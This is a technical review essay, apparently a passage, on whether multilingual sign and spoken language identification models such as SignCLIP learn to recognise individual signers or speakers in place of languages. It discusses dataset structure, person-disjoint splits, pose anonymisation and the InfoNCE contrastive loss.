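# Signer and speaker identity as a shortcut for language identification in multilingual embedding models

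## Language identification, embeddings and shortcuts

Language identification is the task of deciding which language a clip is in, regardless of what the person in it is saying. It is called sign language identification for video of signing and spoken language identification for audio. A model can do well at either by recognizing the people in the clips rather than the language. Suppose a research group trains a model on video of Greek and British signers. One of the Greek signers, Eleni, appears in a few dozen training clips and uses Greek Sign Language in all of them. The group then gives the model a new clip of Eleni, and the model correctly outputs "Greek". It could have done so using only her build, the length of her forearms and the way she carries her shoulders, without using the signs at all. A model that relied on her appearance would also output "Greek" for a clip of Eleni using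 British Sign Language.

The example is based on a system described in Gebre's (2015) doctoral thesis, which distinguished British from Greek Sign Language and was, to Gebre's knowledge, the first published work on the task. Clips of the same signers appeared in both the training and the test data, and Gebre asks whether the system might be "identifying people instead of sign languages". The same doubt now applies to models that handle dozens of languages, and to speech. The TidyLang Challenge, a 2026 competition in spoken language identification, chose speakers who each use several languages, so that a system could not identify the language just by recognising the speaker.

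### What the task is for

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Visual Sign Language Identification* (Gebre, Crasborn and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes identification, which works out the language from the signs, from recognition, which works out what the signs mean when the language is already known. The same distinction applies to speech, where recognition turns audio into text. Identification usually comes first, because a recogniser for one language is of little use on another.

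The traditional example of a use for language identification is a telephone exchange that has to pass callers to somebody who speaks their language. *An Overview of Indian Spoken Language Recognition from Machine Learning Perspective* (Dey, Sahidullah and Saha, 2022) adds voice assistants that switch to a recogniser for the user's language. Translation systems need the source language identified before they can load the right resources, and Gebre and colleagues also mention large audiovisual archives, where the language of each recording has to be catalogued.

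Much language identification now happens during the preparation of training data. *Emilia2* (2026) describes a collection of 229,000 hours of speech in 41 languages for training speech generators. A model named FireRedLID identifies the language of each segment, and that label determines which of two recognisers transcribes it. *CAST* (2026), a system for captioning English-language television, uses identification to filter out foreign speech before transcription. Its recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, is fixed to English and may return plausible English words that nobody said when it receives foreign speech. A small version of Whisper therefore checks each stretch of speech first and admits it if the probability of English exceeds 0.8. Harder cases go to a larger identification model. The small model settled 9,206 of 9,842 decisions in a sample of 100 television items. Rejected stretches get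 no caption, so accented English goes uncaptioned if the filter mistakes it for a foreign language.

Language identification errors can spread into the transcription and even the punctuation, according to *FireRedASR2S* (2026), which presents the recognition system that includes FireRedLID. In *Anuvani-LID*, Fernandes and Choudhary (2026) give the example of a call in Maithili, a language of northern India and Nepal, being sent to a Hindi recogniser, which degrades every later step. They also note that most of Whisper's supposed Welsh translation data was English audio mislabelled as Welsh.

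A model that identified languages by recognising people would label an archive correctly if it had seen every signer before and each signer used only one language. If one signer changed language, the model would mislabel their signing in the new language, but overall accuracy would barely fall.

### What separates languages, and what else is in a clip

Spoken languages differ at several levels. According to Dey and colleagues, a language generally has between 15 and 50 phonemes, the basic units of its pronunciation. Two languages may share many phonemes but differ in their phonotactics, the sequences of phonemes they permit. Languages also differ in word structure, syntax, rhythm, stress and intonation. A system cannot extract words and grammar directly from a waveform, so most research has concentrated on the lower levels. The drawback is that the acoustic measurements that describe a vowel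 also describe the voice that produced it.

Indian languages can differ in subtle ways. Tamil has more strongly retroflex consonants (those made with the tongue curled back) than Hindi, Gujarati contrasts breathy with ordinary voice on its vowels, and Punjabi uses tone to distinguish words. Fernandes and Choudhary, who list these cues, note that many of them are sparse and that a one-second clip may contain none. The speaker's voice is present throughout the speech, so the speaker's identity can be a more dependable source of information than these cues, particularly on short clips.

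There are over 200 sign languages. They are not mutually intelligible, and they are not signed versions of the surrounding spoken languages. Each sign combines a handshape, a palm orientation, a location on or near the body and a movement, often with a component from the face, head or torso. According to *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (Moryossef, 2023), the inventories of two languages may overlap only in part, and each language has rules about which features can be combined. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes* (Granero-Moya, del Corral Farrarós et al., 2026) describes handshapes by five features: which fingers are active, how far they bend, whether they spread, where the thumb is and whether it touches them. American and Catalan Sign Language share all five, but in the two coding schemes that the paper aligns, American Sign Language has more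 categories for the first two.

*Automatic sign language identification* (Gebre, Wittenburg and Heskes, 2013) started from the hypothesis that sign languages use handshapes, locations and movements in different proportions. Such differences can help identify a language even if they are not absolute, and the evidence from them accumulates over a clip.

The signal that distinguishes one sign language from another may also be weak. Gebre and colleagues wrote in 2014 that sign languages differ little in their phonology, though perhaps more in how signers articulate it. Many signs resemble what they stand for, and signers in many countries use facial expressions and the space in front of them in similar ways, so the languages look alike on video. Individual signers also have their own styles, much as speakers have their own voices. The team acknowledged that it was unknown whether two signers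 of one language differ in the same way as two languages do. If they do, there is no obvious reason why a model would separate signer from language.

Besides the language and the speaker's identity, a speech signal carries the speaker's emotional state, the characteristics of the microphone or telephone line, and room noise. Video includes the background, the lighting, and the camera's angle and distance. A classifier can use any of these to identify the language, just as it can use a face. Gebre and colleagues used videos of six sign languages that came from more than one source. They saw that a classifier could have sorted the videos perfectly by background alone, so they subtracted the background before training. The same method can't remove the signer, because the signs are movements of the signer's body.

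### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a clip or a text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. *SignCLIP* (Jiang, Sant and colleagues, 2024) embeds short clips of signing and pieces of written text in the same space, with 768 numbers for each. The model can score how well a clip fits a text by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher total means a better fit.

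The model learns its embeddings through contrastive training. At each step it processes a batch of clips with their matching texts, and training adjusts it to move each clip closer to its own text and further from the others. Jiang and colleagues first tried this on the German manual alphabet. Each batch held 35 different signs, most of them letters, and each sign was paired with a short English sentence that named it. Training moved a clip of one letter towards its own sentence and away from the other 34. The procedure specifies only which clips and texts belong together, and does not favour properties of the hand over properties of the person as a basis for matching them.

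Once trained, such a model can classify clips without a separate classifier. The user writes a short text for each possible answer, embeds the texts and the clip, and ranks the texts by how well they match the clip. For sign language identification, Jiang and colleagues used texts that contained only language tags. The correct language ranked first for 99% of the test clips, but they questioned the value of this result, calling the task "ill-defined" because the model can learn to identify the signers. The ranking produces only a label and a score, which do not show whether the model relied on the signing or on the signer's appearance.

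### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule for making decisions that scores well on the usual benchmarks but breaks down under harder conditions. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary test exposes it. A shortcut also works on those new examples and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

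They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the positions change, because it learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons are smaller. As long as the test pictures share the training layout, classifying by shape, position or pixel count produces the same score.

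A medical example is closer to the signer case. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues remark that it did this without learning much about pneumonia. The shortcut is stronger when the model recognises a signer instead of a hospital and predicts a language instead of a disease. A hospital has patients with and without pneumonia, so knowing the hospital only shifts the odds. But Eleni appears in the data only in Greek Sign Language, so recognising her in a clip is enough to identify the language.

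Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as a shortcut depends on what people want from the system. For language identification, that is fairly clear. Gebre says an ideal system should be independent of content, context and vocabulary, and robust to differences between signers. The TidyLang Challenge organisers likewise describe reliance on a speaker's personal traits as shortcut learning, and want systems to use phonetic and phonotactic cues instead.

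More data will not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Adding a thousand Greek signers might make it harder for a model to recognize individuals, but if each of them uses only Greek Sign Language, a signer's identity still predicts the language. The model may not rely on this shortcut, and finding out whether it does requires data with the right structure.

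### Nested data, crossed data and person-disjoint splits

The relevant structure is which people appear in which languages. Data are nested when each person appears in only one language, and crossed when the same people appear in several. The table shows the number of clips for each of four signers in an invented example.

| Signer | Nested: Greek | Nested: British | Crossed: Greek | Crossed: British |
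|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eleni | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Nikos | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ruth | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Tom | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A model that recognises the four signers can label all 80 clips in the nested half correctly. Recognising the signers does not help in the crossed half, where each signer is equally likely to be using either language.

A random split of the nested clips will almost certainly put all four signers in both the training set and the test set. A person-disjoint split, also called signer-independent or speaker-independent, prevents this by keeping everyone in the test set out of the training set. In this example, Eleni and Ruth might go into the training set, and Nikos and Tom into the test set. Researchers can split both nested and crossed data this way, but the split does not change whether the data are nested or crossed.

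Such splits vary widely in size. The main test set of Fernandes and Choudhary contains 1,308 speakers of 23 languages, none of whom are among the 34,034 speakers from the same collection in the training data. Gebre and colleagues had five signers for each sign language. They trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every signer. Each training set therefore had only four signers per language from which to learn what signers of that language have in common.

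Nested data, in which each person appears in only one language, are the norm. *TidyVoice* (2026) sorts the contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech, by how many languages they recorded. Over 212,000 recorded one language, and around 4,500, or roughly one contributor in fifty, recorded more than one. This split reflects how such collections are assembled more than how many languages people speak. Dey and colleagues cite an estimate that only some 40% of people speak a single language, so many of the 212,000 could presumably have recorded a second.

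Tidy-X, the dataset behind the TidyLang Challenge, was built from the multilingual minority of speakers. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (2026), an entry to the challenge, reports that the dataset contains 4,474 speakers, 40 languages and about 457 hours of speech, with two to ten languages per speaker. In a 2015 thesis, Gebre had asked for equivalent sign language data, with clips of the same signers in two or more sign languages. Gebre conceded that without such clips, researchers cannot properly answer whether a classifier recognizes languages or signers' bodies.

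## How SignCLIP identifies sign languages

Jiang and colleagues trained SignCLIP on Spreadthesign, an online dictionary that shows the sign for a word or phrase in many sign languages. They kept only the entries with English text, which left 456,913 pairs of video and text, or about 500 hours of signing. The pairs cover 18,423 concepts in 41 sign languages, and the average clip lasts about four seconds.

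### Who signs in Spreadthesign

Each concept usually has just one clip in each language. For example, "umbrella" has one clip in Greek Sign Language and one in British Sign Language. Jiang and colleagues warn that this makes the training "prone to overfitting the exact signs by particular signers". They list the number of signers as unknown.

According to Spreadthesign, each country has its own team responsible for its language. *A Multilingual Dictionary for Sign Languages* (Hilzensauer and Krammer, 2015) reports that each team films its own clips, always against an orange-brown background with the signers in long-sleeved black shirts. Teams without a studio can use the one in Sweden at the European Sign Language Centre, which runs Spreadthesign. The goal at the time was 15,000 entries per country. In Austria, the deaf staff of a single university centre did all the filming. Since each country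 films its own language, each signer probably appears in only one language, although the published accounts do not rule out exceptions.

The project's internal website showed who signed the videos, but only partners could log in to see this. The best public count, in *MLSLT* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), covers a small part of the dictionary. The researchers collected 11,741 clips in ten of its languages to study translation, and used face recognition software to tell the signers apart. They found 79 people, or about eight per language if nobody signed in more than one. The whole dictionary may well have more signers, and the number could differ greatly between countries.

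Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 98% of the clips to training and 1% each to validation and testing. The average language has about 11,000 clips. Even if 50 people had shared the signing equally, each would have about 220 clips, about 215 of them in the training set. Nearly everyone in the test set therefore almost certainly also appears in the training set.

The signers in the test set also appear in the training data, but the signs generally do not. If the only Greek clip for "umbrella" goes into the test set, the Greek training data no longer contain that sign, and the model has to identify the language of an unfamiliar sign made by a person who appears in hundreds of training clips. There are exceptions because some entries overlap. The dictionary has both "sew" and "sewing", for example, and some phrases contain signs that also have their own entries. Otherwise, the linguistic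 evidence has to come from general properties of the language, such as its preferred handshapes and locations. A four-second clip contains little of this evidence, but it shows the signer's build throughout.

### What the poses keep

SignCLIP takes poses as input instead of video images. A program called MediaPipe Holistic converts each video frame into a pose, the coordinates of 543 points on the body, hands and face. Jiang and colleagues discard the legs and keep only the outline of the face, which leaves 203 points. Converting frames to poses removes clothes, skin, hair and background. Spreadthesign's rules on shirts and backgrounds had already made some of these uniform.

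The next step adjusts for the signer's size and position in the frame. It scales each pose so that the signer's shoulders are on average one unit apart and puts the midpoint between them at the origin. A signer who stands closer to the camera then has roughly the same coordinates as one who stands further away.

Bodies still differ after this scaling. Suppose Eleni and Ruth both have shoulders 40 centimetres wide, but Eleni's forearm is 26 centimetres long and Ruth's is 24. After scaling, Eleni's forearm measures 0.65 units and Ruth's 0.60 in every clip they record. Signers also still differ in the outline of their faces, the speed and size of their movements, where their hands rest, and whether they are left-handed. Differences between recordings remain too. A low camera changes the apparent proportions of the body, and one team may leave a longer pause before each sign than another.

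The SignCLIP version that scored 0.99, E6.1, also drops redundant points and moves each wrist to the position that MediaPipe's hand model gives. It then subtracts the average for the whole dictionary from each coordinate and divides the result by the standard deviation. This calculation is the same for everyone, so it preserves the differences between people. Some other versions randomly mirrored poses during training, which makes handedness less informative, but E6.1 did not.

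There is evidence that the camera setup affects poses extracted from this dictionary. Östling, Börstell and Courtaux (2018), in *Visual Iconicity Across Sign Languages*, ran an older pose estimation program on about 120,000 Spreadthesign videos to find out which signs use two hands. Checking a sample by eye, they found that in Czech and Russian Sign Language, only three in ten signs that the program classified as two-handed really were. The main cause was the camera setup, which left the idle hand partly in the frame, where its slight movements led to misclassifications. As a result, the program classified 95.5% of the Czech signs for single English words as two-handed, compared with 71% across all languages.

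A classifier trained on those poses could have learned to associate a visible second hand with Czech. MediaPipe detects hands directly, whereas Östling and colleagues estimated their position by extending the line of the forearm, so SignCLIP's data may not contain this error. But removing the signer's identity from the poses would not remove traces of a camera setup that a national team uses for thousands of clips.

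*SignRep* (2025), a more recent system for learning representations of signing, uses a stricter adjustment. It rebuilds each pose from its joint angles using standard bone lengths, the medians from a large multilingual collection of YouTube videos, so Eleni's forearm and Ruth's would be equally long. The stated purpose is to avoid "leakage of person-specific features", but the angles still contain the signer's timing and style of movement.

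### Ranking the language tags

During training, every text begins with two tags, one for the written language and one for the sign language. For example, the text for an American Sign Language clip of "Hello, can I help you?" is `<en> <ase> Hello, can I help you?` One neural network processes the sequence of poses and another processes the text. Each averages its output over the sequence to produce a single embedding. Training uses the InfoNCE contrastive loss with batches of 448 pairs.

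For language identification, Jiang and colleagues kept the tags and left out the sentence, so the text for American Sign Language was only the bracketed tags "en" and "ase". They report recall@1, the share of clips for which the correct text ranks first. E6.1 scored 0.99, while random guessing among 41 languages would score about 0.02.

Jiang and colleagues describe this result as achieved "without any direct supervision", which is true in that they did not train a separate language classifier. But every training text contained the correct language tag, so the model had a language label for each training clip, and anything that helped it predict the tag also helped it match the clip with its text.

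On the 4,531 test clips, a score of 0.99 means about 45 errors. The score is an average over clips, so languages with few clips hardly affect it. When Östling and colleagues downloaded the dictionary's videos, they had over 5,500 Czech signs for single English words but only 56 Cuban ones. A model could misidentify every clip in a language that small and still score 0.99.

The same version did much worse when it had to find the full text for a clip. It ranked the correct text first among 3,939 distinct texts for 40% of the test clips. This is still far above chance, and recognising the signer could not explain it, because knowing that a clip shows Eleni does not help to tell whether she is signing "umbrella" or "potato". The embeddings must therefore contain a good deal of information about the signing. The model may use some of that information to identify languages, but the retrieval score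 does not show whether it does.

That does not resolve the doubt that led Jiang and colleagues to call the task "ill-defined". Their paper and its appendices report no language identification test on signers absent from the training data or on poses with the signer's appearance removed. SignCLIP may use the shortcut, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Anonymised poses

Jiang and colleagues did train one version, E6.2, on anonymised poses. It takes the signer's appearance from the first frame of the clip, subtracts it from the poses and adds an average pose in its place. Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2024), in *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*, describe what appears to be the same method in more detail. If *P* is the sequence of poses, *P*₀ its first frame and *M* the average pose, the anonymised sequence is

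*P* − *P*₀ + *M*.

The method assumes that the clip starts with the signer at rest, and it leaves the hands unchanged.

Suppose Eleni's elbow hangs 0.75 units below her shoulders in the first frame, while the elbow in the average pose hangs 0.70 units below. The method raises her elbow by 0.05 units throughout the clip, so that the first frame matches the average. When she lifts her upper arm level with her shoulders, her elbow is at shoulder height, but the anonymised pose puts it 0.05 units higher. The elbow of a signer with average proportions would be at shoulder height in the anonymised pose. Eleni's longer arm is therefore still detectable once she moves, and the rhythm of her signing is unchanged.

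Moryossef and colleagues measured how much information about the signer remains in anonymised poses. They trained a network to recognise 226 signs from a collection of Turkish Sign Language, froze it, and trained a new final layer to identify the signer instead. It identified the right person 80% of the time with the original poses and 65% with anonymised ones, compared with 3% for random guessing. Accuracy in recognising the signs also fell, from 81% to 64%, when they trained and tested on anonymised poses.

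Anonymisation reduced SignCLIP's accuracy less. E6.2 ranked the correct full text first for 37% of test clips, compared with 40% for E6.1, a difference of about 135 clips. E6.1 may have benefited somewhat from the signer's appearance, for instance in choosing between texts with different language tags. Anonymisation may also have damaged the signing itself, as it did in the Turkish data. The retrieval score cannot separate these explanations because it combines everything that helps to find the right text.

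The small drop also does not show that identity is unimportant for identifying languages. Most of the difficulty in retrieval is finding the right concept, and a signer's appearance does not help with that. Jiang and colleagues report the language identification score of 0.99 only for E6.1. A score for E6.2 would have shown whether language identification depends on the signer's resting posture. But even a score of 0.99 would not have ruled out the shortcut, because Moryossef and colleagues could still often identify the signer.

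### Results on American datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested SignCLIP on several public collections of American Sign Language from outside the dictionary, without training it on them first. It did badly, but the task was to name the sign in each clip, so the result does not show that SignCLIP had only learned to recognise signers.

| Collection | Signers | Possible signs | Correct sign ranked first | Median rank of correct sign |
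|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PopSign ASL | 47 | 250 | 3% | 62 |
| ASL Citizen | 52 | 2,731 | 0% | 1,296 |
| Sem-Lex | 41 | 3,837 | 1% | 853 |

A random ranking of the 2,731 signs in ASL Citizen would put the correct one at about 1,366 on average, so the model was barely better than chance there. But these results don't measure language identification, because every clip is in American Sign Language and the model had to choose between signs. They also come from a different version of SignCLIP from the one that scored 0.99.

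Part of the problem was that the labels were written in styles that did not appear in the model's training data. ASL Citizen writes its labels in capitals, and Sem-Lex joins words with underscores. When Jiang and colleagues converted the labels to lower case and kept only those that also occur in Spreadthesign, the median rank for ASL Citizen improved to 187 out of 1,625. They also trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, which avoids the written labels, and it identified the correct sign for 23% of the ASL Citizen clips. Further training of SignCLIP itself raised this to 60%, close to the best published result of 63%.

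The American clips could have provided a limited test of language identification, but the paper does not report one. Jiang and colleagues could have ranked the language tags for each clip and counted how often American Sign Language came first. Few if any of the signers are likely to appear in Spreadthesign, so recognising them would not have helped the model. A high score would still have been hard to interpret, since a model that happened to associate home-made videos with American Sign Language would also have scored well.

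### Later work

*Multilingual Gloss-free Sign Language Translation* (Tan, Miyazaki and Nakadai, 2025) repeats the warning that the task is ill-defined and proposes labelling the language of each token instead of the whole clip. Its system translates ten sign languages into written text, and an early part of the network learns to output one language tag for every token of the translation. If a clip in American Sign Language has a three-token translation, the network should output the American Sign Language tag three times.

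The tags helped when the system handled many languages. With ten sign languages and ten written languages, they raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 3.87 to 4.58. With only two of each, they lowered the score from 7.48 to 6.22.

But all the tokens in a clip have the same tag, so a network that recognised Eleni could output "Greek" for each of them without using the signs. Labelling by token therefore does not remove the shortcut. Nor do the data, because Tan and colleagues used the ten-language collection by Yin and colleagues, who had divided it at random by sentence and not by signer. Tan and colleagues report translation scores but no accuracy for language identification, so their results do not show what the tags were based on.

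*Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings* (2026) comes closer to the control that SignCLIP's test lacks. It uses a model trained on American Sign Language to look up signs in six other sign languages. Where the datasets identify their signers, the search leaves out all clips of the person in the query, so the model cannot find the right entry simply by matching the signer's body. The study does not test language identification, because the task is to find a sign within a known language. Applying the same rule to Spreadthesign would first require a record of who signs in each clip, which Yin and colleagues had to reconstruct from the signers' faces.

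## How contrastive training can come to encode the person

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE, the loss that SignCLIP minimises, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) as a way to learn from speech, images and text without labels. CLIP, which SignCLIP adapts, applied this loss to 400 million captioned pictures. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), an overview of such models, later applications have kept the same kind of loss and changed only the data and the task.

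### The InfoNCE loss

Take a batch of *N* clips, each with its own text. The loss for clip *i* is

*L*ᵢ = −ln [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / *τ*) ],

where the sum runs over all *N* texts in the batch. The score *s*ᵢⱼ measures how well clip *i* fits text *j*, so *s*ᵢᵢ is the clip's score with its own text. The temperature *τ* is a positive number, and a small value magnifies the differences between scores. The exponential function makes every term positive, which turns the fraction into the correct text's share of the total. The loss is zero if that share is 1, and it grows as the share falls. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

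Suppose a batch has three texts, the temperature is 1, and a clip of Eleni scores 2 with its own text and 1 and 0 with the others. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the correct text has 67% of the total and the loss is 0.41 nats. If all three scores were equal, the correct text would have a third of the total and the loss would be 1.10 nats. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) explains that CLIP averages this loss with the loss for matching each text to the right clip.

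The formula depends only on the scores, so a feature of the signer's body raises the loss only if it raises the score of a wrong text relative to the correct one. Eleni's long forearms might raise the score of every text with the Greek tag. For her clips, those texts include the correct one and none in other languages, so the loss falls.

Van den Oord and colleagues derive the best possible score. For a clip and a text, its exponential is proportional to the probability of the text given the clip, divided by the text's overall probability. Any feature of a clip that changes how likely each text is to belong to it can therefore help. In nested data the signer changes those probabilities a great deal, because a clip of Eleni never comes with a British tag.

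### What the language is worth in a batch of 448

If the 41 languages have equal shares of the 448 texts in a SignCLIP batch, each language has about 11. A model that uses no information from a clip assigns every text a probability of 1/448, giving a loss of ln 448 = 6.10 nats. A model that identifies only the clip's language can exclude texts in the other 40 languages and divide the probability equally among the remaining 11, giving a loss of 2.39 nats. Identifying the language therefore reduces the loss by ln 41 = 3.71 nats, or 61%.

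A model could instead learn nothing about sign languages and memorise which tag goes with which signer. In nested data, this would exclude the same texts and lower the loss by the same 3.71 nats.

| What the model can tell from a clip | Texts left | Loss (nats) | Saving (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 448 | 6.10 | 0 |
| The language, from the signing | 11 | 2.39 | 3.71 |
| The signer, if each uses one language | 11 | 2.39 | 3.71 |
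| Both the language and the signer | 11 | 2.39 | 3.71 |
| The signer, if each uses two languages equally | 22 | 3.08 | 3.02 |

A model can reduce the loss by memorising which language each signer uses or by learning to identify the language from the signing, but doing both reduces it no further than doing either one. If each signer used two languages, memorising each signer's languages would still reduce the loss by 3.02 nats, but the model would have to identify which of the two a clip was in to reduce it by the other 0.69.

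*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that each wrong candidate affects the next adjustment to the model in proportion to that candidate's share of the total. A successful lookup reduces the shares of the 437 or so texts in other languages to almost nothing, so they hardly affect training any more. Training then puts little pressure on the model to learn what distinguishes the languages.

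These figures involve several simplifications. The languages in Spreadthesign are far from equally frequent, which makes the reduction in loss smaller than ln 41. Random batches do not contain exactly 11 texts per language, which raises the loss from guessing within a language to about 2.44 nats. The calculation also assumes that the lookup recognises every signer. If it recognised half of them and guessed for the rest, it would reduce the loss by 1.86 nats. It also assumes that the signer's identity reveals only the language. If one member of a national team had recorded most of the medical vocabulary, recognising that person would narrow the choice further.

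Knowing a clip's language lowers the contrastive loss by as much in a large batch as in a small one. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.40 nats. Knowing which of 41 equally frequent languages a clip was in would still lower that loss by ln 41, or about 3.71 nats.

### Texts in the same language

A model that identifies only the language can still reduce its loss by 2.39 nats, but to do so it must distinguish "umbrella" from the ten or so other Greek texts in the batch. Training therefore forces SignCLIP to encode the signs themselves, without forcing it to discard information about the signer.

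Suppose the score is *a* + *b*, where *a* measures how well the signer fits the tag and *b* measures how well the signing fits the rest of the text. Each exponential is then the product exp(*a*/*τ*) × exp(*b*/*τ*). When the clip shows Eleni, *a* is the same for all the Greek texts, because they have the same tag. The factor exp(*a*/*τ*) therefore appears in the numerator and in every Greek term of the denominator, and cancels out when the Greek texts are compared with each other. The part of the score that depends on Eleni has no effect on the loss in those comparisons, but it lowers the loss in comparisons with texts in other languages, where *a* is lower.

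Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder that minimises the contrastive loss discards any feature that the correct match and all the wrong candidates always share. SignCLIP's batches do not meet this condition, because most of their texts are in other languages. The proof also concerns altered copies of single images and assumes an unlimited number of wrong candidates, so it does not apply directly to clips and texts.

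The model needs the language tag less if it can already recognize signs. If it recognizes the sign for "umbrella" and only one text in the batch contains that word, the word is enough to find the match. The tag is necessary only when the batch contains "umbrella" in two languages. Spreadthesign has about 25 clips per concept, so in random batches this would happen to roughly one clip in 43, or ten clips per batch. Choosing at random between two texts gives a loss of 0.69 nats. For a model that could recognize every sign, identifying the language would therefore reduce the average loss by only 0.02 nats per clip.

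Knowing the language is thus worth 3.71 nats to a model that cannot recognize any signs and almost nothing to one that recognizes them all. This suggests that a shortcut to the language is most useful early in training. SignCLIP ended up between these extremes, finding the right text for 40% of the test clips. For signs it cannot identify confidently, excluding texts in other languages still helps. The language also helps identify the sign itself, because the same movement can mean different things in two languages. Jiang and colleagues do not report what the model learned at each stage of training.

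### The preference for easy features

Using either the signer or the signing can lower the loss by the same 3.71 nats, so the loss alone does not determine which one a model will use. In a related result, Robinson and colleagues prove that for any single feature, some encoders that reach the lowest possible loss keep it and others discard it. Their proof assumes that features vary independently, which signer and language do not in nested data, but it does show that minimizing the loss would not by itself rule out a shortcut. Which feature a model uses also depends on how easily the network learns each one.

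In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied this with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it, and treats them as the matching pair. In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits, the first always 20 pixels wide and the second varying in size. When both were 20 pixels wide, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings recognised the first digit 98.7% of the time. This fell to 87.5% when the second digit was 50 pixels wide and to 24.9% at 60 pixels, not far above the 16.6% for an untrained network. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed at about 99%. A network trained with labels recognised both digits at least 99% of the time at every size.

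This effect, in which learning one feature stops a model from learning another, is called feature suppression. Chen and colleagues also produced it by attaching the same random number to both copies of each image. A few bits were enough to stop the model from learning useful features of the image. Changing the contrastive loss or batch size did not prevent this, and offsetting each additional bit would have required a batch about twice as large. Nine bits can encode 512 values, more than the number of pairs in a SignCLIP batch. Language is a weaker cue because, with 41 equally frequent languages, knowing the language provides only 5.4 bits and leaves 11 candidates in the batch. It could not fully replace the signs in the way the random number replaced the image.

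An encoder with a lower loss can even produce worse embeddings for some purposes. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower losses tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse. Colour was an easy feature, in that a classifier could identify it from the output of an untrained network. The same test on an untrained SignCLIP network could show whether signers are easier to identify than languages, but Jiang and colleagues do not report doing it.

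Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, studied a setting closer to SignCLIP's, matching pictures with captions. They drew each picture's own number at the top of the picture and added it to the end of its captions. They then trained a small model, VSE++, from scratch on these pairs and fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on them. The table shows how well the models then matched pictures and captions without numbers. The score is the sum of six recall percentages, so the maximum is 600.

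| Model | Dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP | MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++ | Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++ | MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

Both models achieved perfect scores when the test pairs also had numbers. VSE++ had learned to match the numbers and almost nothing else. When the numbers appeared only in the pictures or only in the captions, CLIP's performance did not drop and VSE++'s dropped slightly at most. This kind of shortcut therefore needs matching cues in both the image or video and its text. In SignCLIP, the signer would be the cue in the video and the tag would be the matching cue in the text. Without the tags, the texts would all be plain English, and recognising the signer would help much less.

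The parallel is not exact, because each number identified a single picture, whereas about 11 texts in a batch have the same language tag. Bleeker and colleagues also tried numbers that several pairs could share, and found less damage when there were fewer possible numbers. Their numbers were meaningless, while the tag is correct information that the model ought to learn. The problem in SignCLIP would be which cue in the video the model uses to predict the tag.

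*SAGE* (2025) explains that CLIP may associate the caption "landbird" with land backgrounds because most pictures with that caption show land. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) shows from the InfoNCE formula that training pulls the embedding of a background towards the text for an object if the two often occur together. The same would apply to a signer and a language tag that often occur together.

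The wrong candidates in a batch do not necessarily prevent a model from encoding the person. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) describes a simulation with simple linear encoders and paired data, in which an irrelevant feature on one side of each pair was correlated with an irrelevant feature on the other. InfoNCE mostly recovered the real signal until the correlation reached about 0.88. It then failed, because the irrelevant features linked the two members of a pair just as the signal did. In nested data, where each signer appears with only one language tag, signer and tag are as strongly associated as they can be.

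The number of signers may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) considers classifiers trained on images of digits with watermarks. The watermarks predict the label, but using them requires memorising many arbitrary patterns. The theory predicts that a classifier will ignore them until there is enough data to make memorising them worthwhile. By the same reasoning, it would be easy for a model to memorise a few signers with hundreds of clips each, but hard to memorise thousands with a few clips each. This is a prediction about supervised training, and the sign language studies covered so far have not tested it.

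*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) shows that the texts also influence which features a model learns. Additional training on spoken words had raised an audio embedding model's keyword recognition from 13% to 89% but lowered its accuracy on emotions from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then trained it further on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotions or vocal sounds such as laughter, but this made no difference. The captions also described the scene, so the model could match a clip of a man yelling near some ducks to the right caption from the ducks alone.

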